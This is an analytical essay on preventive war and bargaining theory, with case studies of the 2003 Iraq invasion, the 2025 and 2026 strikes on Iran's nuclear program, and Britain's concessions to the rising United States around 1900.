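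According to Debs and Monteiro, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to remain unsure what weapons he had. Proving his weakness to the United States would have revealed it to them too. Debs and Monteiro object that he had faced these audiences for more than a decade, so this motive cannot explain why the war came in 2003. That is true, but the bluff may have become more dangerous after September 11, when American leaders began to act on weaker suspicions.

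He may also have expected a much smaller attack. In 1998, after Iraq turned inspectors away, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days and then stopped. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) argues that this success weakened the threat of a full war. In his model, a rising state does not know how far it can go before its rival responds with limited strikes or an invasion. If the rival is good at limited strikes, the rising state expects those and takes more risks. Schram also notes that Iraq had another reason to obstruct inspectors, since an enemy could use what they learned about its weapons and their locations.

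By 2003 Saddam had little to gain from openness if the United States meant to remove him anyway. Butt cites an account in which Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told a commander that in planning for Iraq "we cannot accept surrender." Butt also cites press reports that Iraqi intermediaries offered to let thousands of American troops or FBI agents search the country, and that the administration rebuffed them. These offers, made on the eve of war, might have been a trick to gain time. But the United States also had a commitment problem, since Saddam could not be sure it would leave him alone once he had shown he was defenseless.

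### Hidden programs and mistaken wars

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory of arming with the Iraq War. They treat a shift in power as a choice, because the largest sudden shifts usually come from a decision to build weapons. Most earlier models treat a shift in power as something that happens on its own, like economic growth. Kocher points out in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that the economies of Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s, but the United States did not see either country as a military threat. A state that decides to arm has to pay for the program before it has the weapon, and its rival can attack in the meantime.

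In a simplified version with invented numbers, a nuclear weapon is worth 10 units to the rising state, and the program to build it costs 1. An attack would end the program and do the rising state 20 units of damage. The rival would lose 100 units if the rising state got the weapon and 20 from fighting a war to prevent that.

If the rival is sure to see the program in time, it will attack, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. The rising state would then lose 21 by arming, so it does not arm and there is no war.

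Now suppose that the rival has only a 20 percent chance of detecting the program, and attacks only if it does. Arming is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 to the rising state, so the state has a reason to arm secretly. With these numbers, the chance of detection has to be at least 30 percent to deter the state from arming.

The rival can work this out too, so seeing nothing no longer reassures it. It will attack without proof if it thinks the chance of a hidden program is above 20 percent. But neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the rising state never armed, its rival would have no reason to attack without proof, so the state would gain by arming in secret. If it always armed, its rival would always attack. Both therefore have to act unpredictably, and the rival's estimate of the chance of a hidden program settles at 20 percent, where attacking and waiting look equally good.

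At that level, 80 of every 100 attacks without proof hit a state that is not arming. If the rival would lose only 5 from the war, its suspicion settles at 5 percent, and 95 of every 100 such attacks hit a state that is not arming. When the rival would lose little from a war, the threat of attack deters most states from arming, but the rival is also willing to attack on slight evidence. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not building weapons.

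One explanation is that the United States expected an easy victory over Iraq in 2003, as in 1991, and could not rule out a secret weapons program. It did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear program but could do far more damage in return.

The claim that visible programs do not lead to war fits 1914 less well. Russia went ahead with an arms program that Germany knew about, and Germany went to war. The model seems to work best when the stronger state can threaten a war that would do it little harm, as the United States could against Iraq.

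### Lake's objections

David Lake, another political scientist, thinks bargaining theory explains only part of the war. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (Lake 2010), he accepts that Saddam could not credibly promise to stay disarmed. But he argues that leaders in both Washington and Baghdad deluded themselves, and that the Bush administration's belief that Saddam was uniquely evil made the commitment problem impossible to solve. He argues that scholars need a new theory of war that accounts for such biases, though he still describes war as a failure of bargaining in *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025).

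In a 2013 exchange with Debs and Monteiro, Lake questioned whether Washington was really uncertain. He wrote that everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing these weapons. If so, the war came from a false belief, and a model of how rational leaders respond to doubt misses the main cause. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were unsure whether Saddam was arming and feared finding out too late.

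The winter of inspections provides a test of these accounts. Suppose officials initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that Iraq had a nuclear program, and inspectors had an 80 percent chance of finding signs of one if it existed. After the inspectors found nothing, the officials' estimate should have fallen to about 17 percent. Leaders who were truly uncertain should therefore have become less eager for war between November and March, but Butt points out that American leaders became more eager.

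Debs and Monteiro can answer that the administration's threshold was so low that even 17 percent exceeded it. Under a one percent rule, a failure to find a hidden program could have prevented the war only if inspectors had about a 99 percent chance of finding one. This fits what happened, and Debs and Monteiro admit that the administration demanded exceptionally strong evidence. But their model takes the threshold as given, so it cannot explain why Bush's government considered an Iraqi bomb so catastrophic. Lake at least tries to explain this with his account of bias.

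Lake's other main objection concerns the cost of the war. In the model, a preventive war makes sense only if it is effective and its cost is low. The administration judged effectiveness by whether Saddam fell and gave little thought to governing Iraq afterward. Lake suspects that this neglect was partly deliberate, because the war would have lost much of its public support if the administration had given a realistic estimate of its cost. Debs and Monteiro reply that a theory does not have to capture every feature of a case, and that these misjudgments were not necessary for war. Their reply is less convincing about costs than about the other misjudgments. Their theory makes the expected cost central to the decision, so the reason for the low estimate matters a great deal.

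### Was the fear of Iraqi weapons sincere?

Butt doubts that fear of Iraq's weapons caused the war. He points out that the evidence that it did comes mostly from memoirs and from speeches made as part of a campaign to win support. In July 2002 the head of British intelligence told his government that in Washington "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy." Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, later said that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the one issue everyone could agree on. His remark suggests that officials had several reasons for war, though it does not show that fear of Iraq's weapons was a false one.

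Butt argues that the United States invaded mainly to display its power after the humiliation of September 11. In his account, Afghanistan was too weak for its defeat to impress anyone, but Iraq had an army and had defied the United States for a decade. His best evidence is what Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, said in private. On the evening of the attacks, Rumsfeld said that "we need to bomb something else" to show that the United States would not be pushed around. At the end of the month, he proposed to Bush that the United States seek new regimes in Afghanistan and one or two other states that supported terrorism. These records show that senior Pentagon officials wanted a demonstration of force before anyone had made a public case about weapons. They are weaker evidence of what Bush wanted 18 months later. Lake had already dismissed the argument because he doubted that the administration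 would value a show of force at more than the $50 billion it expected the war to cost. But leaders who thought that American authority was at stake might well have paid that much.

Before 2001, some members of the administration had already wanted to remove Saddam. Butt writes that Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz saw Iraq as unfinished business. This helps explain why they turned to Iraq so quickly, but not why the United States waited until 2003 to invade.

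There is little evidence that the United States fought to spread democracy. Butt finds that the available prewar documents mention a stable, law-abiding Iraq more often than a democratic one, and that officials began to stress democracy in Iraq only in the spring of 2003. Bush told the West Point graduates that Muslims deserved the same freedoms as everyone else, but he added that America could not impose its vision. It is also unlikely that the United States fought for oil profits, because Chinese and Russian companies were among those that received contracts to produce Iraqi oil afterward. The United States may still have had a broader interest in the region. Lake thinks the underlying dispute was over whether the United States or Iraq would dominate the Persian Gulf, which matters largely because of its oil.

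The best way to separate these motives is to ask what each official would have accepted instead of war. An official who feared Iraq's weapons should have welcomed inspections that might remove them, while one who wanted a show of force or a new regime would have seen successful inspections as an obstacle. In August 2002, Secretary of State Colin Powell warned Bush that going to the United Nations might solve the problem without a war, which suggests Powell thought Bush might not want that outcome. American officials also rejected Iraq's late offers and gave the inspectors little help.

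This is strong evidence that disarming Iraq would not have satisfied the administration. It does not rule out a preventive motive, though, because leaders may have feared what Saddam would do once sanctions ended. The Iraq Survey Group found that he hoped to rebuild his weapons programs at that point. On this view, he would still have wanted the weapons after inspectors removed them, so only overthrowing him would end the danger. But British intelligence thought that Iraq would need at least five years after escaping sanctions to produce a nuclear device, and two more to make a warhead.

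The preventive motive was probably necessary for the war, even if some of its planners had other aims. Without the fear of Iraqi weapons, the administration would have struggled to win over Congress and the public. Similarly, in 1956 Dayan wanted to fight Egypt anyway but needed the threat of Egypt's new arms to persuade Israel's cabinet.

### Sixty times the expected cost

American and allied forces took Baghdad in about three weeks. The administration had expected a short, cheap occupation that would leave behind a friendly democracy. Instead, the invasion destroyed the Iraqi state, and American troops stayed until the end of 2011, first fighting an insurgency and then trying to contain a civil war. About 4,500 of them died, along with well over 100,000 Iraqis.

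*Commitment Problems*, a set of course slides on Lake's article, puts the cost to the United States at more than $3 trillion, about 60 times the $50 billion that Lake says the administration expected. The comparison is rough because totals that large usually include long-term costs such as interest and medical care for veterans, but even a much lower figure would change the calculation. At 60 times the expected cost, the war in the earlier example would have cost 300 instead of 5. That is three times the harm of the nuclear weapon it was supposed to prevent, so invading would have been a mistake even if Iraq had been building one.

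## Why was Iran's nuclear program attacked in 2025 after two decades of hesitation?

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. For almost 23 years afterward, Israel and the United States talked about bombing Iran's nuclear sites but relied on sabotage, sanctions and negotiation. Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, and American bombers joined eight days later. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States began a second, much larger war, which was still unresolved in early December.

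By 2025 Iran was much closer to being able to build a bomb than it had been in 2002, but it had been getting closer for years without being attacked. The biggest change in the year before the first strikes was that Israel could expect to suffer less harm if it attacked.

### Sabotage instead of bombs

The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized nuclear weapons program until 2003 (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran has always insisted that its program is peaceful.

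Iran was a harder target than Iraq had been in 1981, because it built its own centrifuges and spread its work over several sites. President George W. Bush had more than 100,000 troops in neighboring Iraq, within reach of militias that Iran armed. In December 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. After a war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist, that finding left Bush without a public case for attacking Iran. According to press reports, in 2008 he turned down an Israeli request for bunker-busting bombs and permission to fly over Iraq.

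Other methods took the place of a strike. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council, which ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

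Sabotage delayed the program somewhat, and an air strike could probably have achieved only a delay too. Sabotage carried less risk of war, since Iran could choose not to retaliate for an attack that nobody admitted.

### Netanyahu and Barak against the security chiefs

In 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, built inside a mountain near Qom. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his defense minister, Ehud Barak, wanted to strike before Iran's sites became too well protected and too advanced for an attack to have a lasting effect, according to recordings of Barak described in The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Wanted To Bomb Iran in 2011*.

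The United States had larger bombs, so it could wait longer than Israel before striking. The two governments could therefore disagree about when it would be too late to act, even if they agreed about Iran's progress. In 2011 and 2012 Israel stopped presenting Iran as a problem for the whole world and hinted that it might soon attack alone. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) describes deep concern in Washington that an Israeli attack could start a regional war.

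Netanyahu and Barak came closest to an attack three times:

- In 2010 they told the military to move to "P Plus," reportedly a code for preparing a strike. Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, and Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, objected.
- In 2011 the new chief of staff, Benny Gantz, said the military was capable of the operation. Barak recalled that two hawkish ministers, Moshe Yaalon and Yuval Steinitz, then objected that Israel's losses could be too great. The heads of Mossad, military intelligence and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, were also opposed.
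- In 2012 the planned date coincided with a joint exercise with the American military, and Israel did not want to implicate the United States.

Accounts of Ashkenazi's objection differ. Barak said the army had told him that its capabilities fell short of what the operation required, according to Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015). An Israeli television report, cited in The Conversation's *How Israel's military stopped Netanyahu attacking Iran*, said Ashkenazi had called air strikes "a strategic mistake" because they could lead to war. Both may be true, since a general who thinks an attack unwise has reason to set a high standard for readiness. Egypt Independent reports that Barak confirmed the recordings were genuine, but he had made them for a biography, and his version holds others responsible for the inaction.

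It is also uncertain whether the two men meant to attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel leaders ordered preparedness for Iran strike in 2010* (2012) left open whether the P Plus order was a step toward war or a signal. A credible threat was useful to Israel either way, because it gave other governments a reason to tighten sanctions. But generals and ministers would probably not have resisted so hard if they had been sure the threat was a bluff.

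Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), written at the height of the scare, that an attack was less likely than the news suggested. They had found that states seldom bomb a rival's nuclear sites without a history of violent conflict between them, and Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. They also doubted that a strike would work, because Iran had scattered its facilities, might be hiding others, and had enough scientists to rebuild without foreign help.

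### The 2015 agreement

Iran elected a more conciliatory president, Hassan Rouhani, in 2013, and two years later it reached an agreement with the United States and five other powers. In return for relief from many sanctions, Iran accepted closer inspections and agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and stockpile no more than 300 kg of it. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

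This was the kind of bargain over power that Chadefaux describes, because Iran gave up part of what would have made it stronger. The bargain also removed most of the case for a strike, since Israel would have been attacking a program that inspectors were watching closely, against the wishes of its main ally.

Critics of the 2015 nuclear deal objected that it let Iran keep its enrichment program and did not cover its missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Some of the limits were due to expire, so a government worried about Iran's long-term strength could see the deal as postponing the danger. In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions. The commitment problem usually concerns whether the rising state will keep its promises, but here the stronger state broke the deal. Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium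 in exchange for sanctions relief that lasted little more than two years.

Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. By the usual measure, reaching that level takes about 99 percent of the work needed to enrich natural uranium to the 90 percent used in weapons.

Kelanic (2026), in *A security dilemma made worse*, argues that Iran was building up its nuclear program to bargain for sanctions relief. Her employer, Defense Priorities, is a think tank that wants a smaller American military role in the Middle East, but she has good evidence. Iran had arranged its centrifuges to enrich uranium in three steps, ending at 60 percent, and had left out the final step to weapons-grade 90 percent. The IAEA carried out 493 inspections in Iran in 2024. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies still judged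 that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

Israel had reason to worry even if Kelanic is right about Iran's intentions. A stockpile built as a bargaining chip would be just as useful for a bomb if Iran's leaders changed their minds.

Yet neither country openly attacked the program between 2018 and 2024. Trump expected sanctions to force Iran into a better deal, and his successor, Joe Biden, tried to restore the old one. Israel went back to sabotage and assassination. Israel still faced Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed militia in Lebanon with an estimated 150,000 rockets and missiles, many of which could reach Israeli cities.

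### Threat and opportunity in June 2025

The threat grew quickly in the months before the attack. According to the IAEA, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent rose from about 180 kg in late October 2024 to 440.9 kg by June 13, 2025, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The Arms Control Association estimates in *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) that before the attack Iran could have produced weapons-grade material for several bombs within a week, and would probably have needed up to six months to build warheads.

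The opportunity to attack improved over roughly the same period. From September 2024 Israel killed much of Hezbollah's leadership and destroyed a large part of its arsenal. In December rebels overthrew Syria's Bashar al-Assad, an important ally of Iran. Iran's missile and drone attacks on Israel in April and October 2024 had done only limited damage. Israel answered the October attack by hitting Iranian air defenses, including Russian-made S-300 systems, which made it easier for Israeli aircraft to return. These exchanges also gave the two countries the history of direct conflict that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found missing in 2012.

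Suppose an Iranian bomb would do Israel 100 units of harm and a strike would lower the chance of one by 20 percentage points. The strike would then prevent 20 units of expected harm. Israel should hold back if it expects retaliation to do 40 units of harm and attack if it expects 10, although the threat is the same in both cases.

The timing suggests that opportunity mattered more than the growing nuclear threat. By 2023 Iran already had enough 60 percent enriched uranium for more than one bomb if it enriched the material further, but Israel did not attack until 2025, six months after Assad fell. The evidence does not fully separate the two explanations, because the stockpile more than doubled over those six months. Netanyahu also said that Iran had recently begun taking steps toward building a weapon, but neither American intelligence nor the IAEA had confirmed this.

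The opportunity was probably temporary as well. Iran could replace its air defenses, and Hezbollah could rearm. This gave Israel a reason to act soon, much as it had attacked Egypt in 1956 while it had allies to fight alongside.

The last condition was American help. Israel had no bomb that could reach the centrifuge halls at Fordow, but the United States had a 30,000-pound bomb made for such targets. Trump was negotiating with Iran when Israel attacked, and he did not send American bombers until Israel controlled much of Iran's airspace. Israel went to war without open American participation, though it may have expected early success to bring Trump in.

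### Twelve days and several estimates of the damage

Israel's first strikes hit nuclear facilities, scientists, military sites and commanders. On June 21 the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and a site at Isfahan, its first direct military attack on Iran's nuclear program, according to Just Security. Iran fired about 500 missiles at Israel, but Israeli and American defenses stopped most of them. Iran retaliated against the United States by attacking Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving a warning. Trump announced a ceasefire on June 23.

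The retaliation was much milder than the generals had feared in 2010. Hezbollah stayed out of the fighting.

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear sites. According to a leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, they had set the program back only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. People disagree partly because they are measuring different things. The strikes badly damaged the plants at Natanz and Fordow and probably left them unable to operate, and rebuilding an industry of that size would take a long time. But Iran would need only a small plant to finish enriching the uranium it already had.

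Most of that uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that the storage areas were too deep for even the largest American bomb, so the United States had attacked the entrances instead. Iran probably also had spare centrifuges in storage.

Inspectors also had not seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the IAEA about on June 12, the day before the attack. They had planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Fuhrmann and Kreps had overestimated how much scattering its known sites would protect Iran, but they were right that an attacker might not know where everything was.

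### Why attack again in February 2026?

After the ceasefire, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and later let inspectors visit only undamaged sites. It also started rebuilding its missile industry. In late December its currency collapsed, setting off protests across the country, and in January the government killed protesters, probably thousands of them. War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?* (2026) describes the country as unusually weak before the war.

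| | 2012 | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 20 percent | 60 percent | No sign of new enrichment; existing 60 percent stock probably underground |
| Hezbollah | Strong | Badly weakened | Badly weakened |
| Syria | Allied with Iran | No longer an ally | No longer an ally |
| United States | Against an Israeli strike | Joined after eight days | Attacked on the first day |

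Iran's nuclear program was less advanced in February 2026 than it had been eight months earlier, but the second attack was much larger than the first. This is strong evidence that a growing nuclear threat alone cannot explain the second war.

Trump gave several reasons for the bombing in a video on February 28. He said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. He also told Iranians to take over their government when the bombing ended. Israel wanted to destroy the nuclear and missile programs and stop Iran from threatening it through Hezbollah and other groups. Netanyahu also hoped the regime would fall.

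The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on weapons, argues that there was no imminent nuclear threat. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on March 2 that his agency saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons," and the next day he denied that Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb. The association found no evidence that Iran had resumed enrichment or tried to dig up its uranium. In 2025, American military intelligence had estimated that if Iran decided to build a force of missiles able to reach the United States, it might need until 2035.

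Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified in March that Iran had not rebuilt the damaged plants or restarted enrichment. There is weaker evidence about what Iran might have been hiding, because inspectors had not seen the bombed sites for eight months. Iran had also kept working at Pickaxe, a deeply buried site near Natanz that the June strikes had not damaged.

American officials' explanations did not depend on an imminent bomb either. One told reporters that Iran's nuclear ambition was the ultimate threat but its conventional missiles were the short-term danger. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said Iran was building missiles and drones as a "conventional shield" for nuclear blackmail. American officials said Iran was producing 100 missiles a month. This is a preventive argument, and the best one the government made. If Iran built enough missiles, it could deter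 a future attack and then resume enriching uranium in safety.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the American attack was preemptive. He said the United States knew that Israel was going to attack, that Iran would respond by hitting American forces, and that striking first would reduce casualties. That may explain why the United States acted when it did, but it can't justify the war as a whole, because the Iranian attack he expected would have been a response to an Israeli attack that Washington might have tried to stop.

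### The offer on the table

Oman had mediated three rounds of talks between the United States and Iran in February. In the last round, on February 26, Iran reportedly offered to stop enriching uranium for several years, accept broad inspections and not accumulate enriched material. After that pause, it wanted to run 30 groups of advanced centrifuges, enriching to as much as 20 percent. The United States reportedly wanted a longer pause, followed by only token enrichment, and offered free nuclear fuel.

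Oman's foreign minister said a deal was within reach. Trump said on February 27 that he was unhappy with how Iran was negotiating, and the war began the next day, although the two sides had scheduled technical talks for the following week.

American officials said afterward that Iran had not been serious about the talks. The Arms Control Association accepts that Iran asked for more enrichment than it needed, but thinks this was unlikely to be its final offer. That assessment seems reasonable, since this was only the third round. The offer did not cover missiles, so even a good nuclear agreement would have left Iran with the missiles that Hegseth called a "shield". But an agreement would have tested Iran's intentions better than bombing did, because inspectors could have looked for the missing uranium.

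The targets also suggest that the nuclear program was not the immediate concern. Grossi said on March 2 that nobody had yet struck a nuclear facility. As of late November, neither country had launched major strikes on the nuclear sites since 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The war could still have served a preventive purpose if it had brought down the government that might build a bomb, which is also how the United States tried to solve the problem in Iraq in 2003.

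### Hormuz and the failed settlements

The first day's strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. On March 8 a council of clerics replaced him with his son Mojtaba, who is close to the hardliners and the Revolutionary Guards. According to Kelanic, the Trump administration had apparently expected the surviving leaders to give in or a popular uprising to remove them, but neither happened.

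Iran retaliated far more widely than in 2025. It attacked targets in at least 13 countries, including the Gulf states that host American bases, and its attacks on ships closed the Strait of Hormuz to most traffic. The strait had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day, roughly a fifth of the world's supply. Iran's earlier restraint was therefore a poor guide to what it would do once its enemies were trying to overthrow its government.

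The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on April 7, but the United States began blockading Iranian ports six days later. On June 17 the two presidents signed a memorandum that ended the blockade, reopened the strait at least temporarily and left the nuclear program for later talks. Iran promised safe passage free of charge for only 60 days. Negotiators met in Doha two weeks later and discussed shipping and money but made no progress on nuclear issues, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

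In early July Iran attacked ships that did not follow its approved route, and the United States responded with air strikes. Trump declared the ceasefire over on July 10 and later restored the blockade. He paused the larger strikes in August. In September, negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift the blockade (The Straits Times, *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, 2026). In October Trump promised not to attack before the congressional elections on November 3. By November 7 the United States was striking Iran again, while Trump claimed progress in the talks (Euronews, *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks*, 2026).

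On December 4 Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that American forces had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, but that tankers were still coming under attack. Trump argued that the blockade was damaging Iran's economy so badly that he needed neither new strikes nor a deal. He also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its own strikes once it formed a new government.

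### Did the attacks set Iran back?

The evidence that the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb comes mainly from June 2025. Iran lost its known enrichment plants and many experienced scientists, so if it had decided to build a bomb in early 2026, it would have needed longer than before the strikes. As far as anyone knows, it has not produced a weapon in the 18 months since. Israel, whose intelligence services found so many Iranian commanders and scientists, might also discover any attempt to build one and attack again.

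American intelligence sources said in May that the 2026 war had done only limited new damage to the nuclear program, which was already in ruins. They also estimated that about 70 percent of Iran's missiles and launchers had survived, partly because Iran could dig out its blocked tunnels with bulldozers. The war therefore did not remove the "shield," if that was its aim.

By July the Pentagon had put the direct cost of operations at $37.5 billion. Kelanic reports that at least 18 American service members had died by August, and that a strike on a girls' school in Minab, apparently by an American missile, killed 175 civilians, most of them children.

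Kelanic thinks the attacks gave Iran stronger reasons to seek a bomb. Ali Khamenei had forbidden nuclear weapons on religious grounds, and American intelligence reportedly considers his son more open to building one. Iran had tried to deter attack by staying close to building a bomb without building one, but its enemies attacked anyway. They did so twice while negotiating with Iran, so it would now find it hard to believe an American promise not to attack if it disarmed.

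Her argument about Iran's motives is persuasive, but what Iran will do is less certain. Its leaders may conclude that they need a bomb, or that trying to make one would provoke another attack before they finished. Closing the strait has also given them a way to hurt their enemies without nuclear weapons. Kelanic herself says that an Iranian bomb is more likely than before the war but not inevitable.

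The loss of inspections is easier to establish. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the 440.9 kg of uranium, which it should normally check every month. It did not know where at Isfahan the new enrichment plant was, or whether the plant held nuclear material. Inspectors had not visited any of the bombed sites since June 2025, and their only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

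In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any action there. Iran's ambassador said that bomb damage made safe access "materially impossible." The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that Grossi had repeatedly found no technical obstacle. Iran's other objection is harder to dismiss. Iran says nobody can guarantee that the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, would not use inspectors' findings to choose targets. Washington has strengthened that suspicion by offering up to $20 million for information about the program.

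Inspections could show that the uranium is still in the tunnels, which would weaken the case for another attack, but they would also confirm where it is. While Iran refuses inspections, its enemies have to guess, as Iraq's enemies did after 1998. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state is most tempted to arm secretly, and its rival to attack without proof, under this kind of uncertainty. The 2025 strikes probably delayed Iran's nuclear program, but they also left Israel and the United States less able to tell how much of that delay remains.

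## Why did Britain make room for the United States instead of fighting it?

Between about 1870 and 1910 the United States overtook Britain, the leading industrial and naval power of the nineteenth century. In Fearon's model, a shift of that size can easily lead to war. The two countries came close to war in 1895, but over the next ten years Britain gave way in one dispute after another and withdrew most of its forces from the Western Hemisphere.

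The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about 23 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1880 and the United States about 15 percent. By 1913 Britain's share had fallen to 14 percent and the American share had risen to 32 percent. *Strategies of Prevention* (Walker 2008) compares the two countries using an index of national capabilities, on which the United States caught up in 1892 and passed Britain for good in 1897.

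The US navy grew later than the US economy, so for some years Britain faced a rival that had caught up economically but not at sea. In the mid-1880s the US fleet was smaller than Sweden's, and in 1892 it had four battleships, far too few to threaten the Royal Navy. By 1907 it was the second-largest in the world.

### Concessions from Venezuela to Alaska

Britain and Venezuela had argued for more than fifty years over the border of British Guiana. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland invoked the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy against European expansion in the Americas, and demanded that Britain accept arbitration. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, replied that the dispute was no business of the United States. In December Congress voted unanimously to pay for a commission that would draw the border, and Cleveland was ready to enforce the result.

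A few weeks later the German Kaiser publicly congratulated Paul Kruger, the president of the Transvaal in southern Africa, on defeating a British-led raid. The British cabinet now faced two quarrels at once, so it gave way to the Americans and agreed to arbitration. In 1899 the arbitrators awarded Britain about 90 percent of the disputed territory, but Britain had accepted that the United States could intervene in a British dispute in South America.

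Some British officials still thought Britain could win a war with the United States. In April 1896 a joint army and navy committee thought the best way to protect Canada was to land troops in the United States. But by the end of the year some naval officers believed that Britain had already lost its superiority in the west of the continent. In January 1897 Lord Lansdowne, the war secretary, argued that trying to keep pace with the United States in the Western Hemisphere would lead to financial ruin.

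Britain next gave way over a canal through Central America. An 1850 treaty prevented either country from building and controlling one alone. After defeating Spain in 1898, the United States had possessions in both the Caribbean and the Pacific and wanted to move warships quickly between them. Under the Hay-Pauncefote Treaty of 1901, Britain let the United States build and control the canal, on condition that ships of all nations paid the same tolls.

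During the negotiations the Admiralty reported that the United States would soon command the Caribbean and its own Pacific waters. Britain could still assemble a stronger fleet there, but only by seriously weakening itself elsewhere. Kennedy, in *A Time to Appease*, writes that the cabinet overruled the Admiralty on the canal, while Walker finds that the Admiralty hardly complained. Both could be right if the navy disliked the canal but doubted that refusing it would save Britain's position. The canal would suddenly shift power toward America by letting its two separated fleets combine. Lansdowne, by then foreign secretary, thought the American navy would dominate the hemisphere with or without it.

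In 1903 Britain and the United States settled the boundary between Alaska and Canada through a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and Lord Alverstone, England's chief justice. President Theodore Roosevelt had let British ministers know he was ready to impose the American line if the tribunal failed. Alverstone sided with the Americans on the main issue. The decision left Canada without a port on the inlets leading to the Klondike goldfields and outraged Canadians.

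By then the Admiralty expected the United States to have 20 battleships by the end of 1905 and doubted that Britain could blockade the American fleet in its Atlantic ports. Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the navy in 1904, called the defense of western Canada "absolutely hopeless" and thought preparing for war with the United States was a waste of time. In January 1905 the Admiralty formally stated that Canada would have to rely mainly on its own resources against an American invasion, and warned the Canadian government to avoid preparations that might antagonize the Americans. Britain withdrew its last regular garrisons from Canada in 1906.

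### Enemies closer to home

The political scientist Christopher Layne argues that Britain backed down over Venezuela because it could not take on another enemy while it faced Germany, France and Russia. The timing of the later concessions supports his argument. Britain gave up its rights over the canal while it was fighting the Boer War in southern Africa. It also looked for help elsewhere, allying with Japan in 1902 and settling its colonial disputes with France in 1904.

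The bargaining model shows how a third country can prevent a war between two others. Suppose Britain has a 60 percent chance of winning now and a 20 percent chance later. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9 and war costs of 0.2, fighting is worth 4.0 and waiting at most 1.0, so Britain attacks. But a war in America might let other rivals seize British possessions elsewhere, which would raise the cost of fighting. If that cost rises above 0.5, fighting is worth less than 1.0 and a deal becomes possible, even though the shift in power is just as large. A smaller stake also raises the cost, because the model measures costs as a share of what is in dispute.

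European threats explain why Britain made its concessions when it did better than they explain why those concessions lasted. After Japan destroyed much of the Russian fleet in 1904 and 1905, Fisher boasted that Britain's battleships were considerably stronger than those of France, Russia and Germany combined. Britain still did not try to recover its position in American waters, probably because the US fleet had grown too large.

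The historian Kenneth Bourne, who studied British plans for war in North America between 1815 and 1908, emphasizes the military balance there. The United States could always invade Canada across a long land border, and Britain responded by threatening the American coast. As the US fleet and coastal defenses grew, that threat lost its force, but Canada remained as exposed as ever. This explains Fisher's pessimism well, but it explains less well why Britain gave way in 1895, when the Royal Navy was still far superior.

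The low stakes help explain that first concession. Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader in the House of Commons, said in January 1896 that Britain had never wanted any South American state's territory. Britain's own security did not depend on the Alaskan coast either. In *Appeasement in International Politics*, Rock finds little evidence for the common belief that dissatisfied states cannot be appeased, and counts Britain's policy toward the United States as a success.

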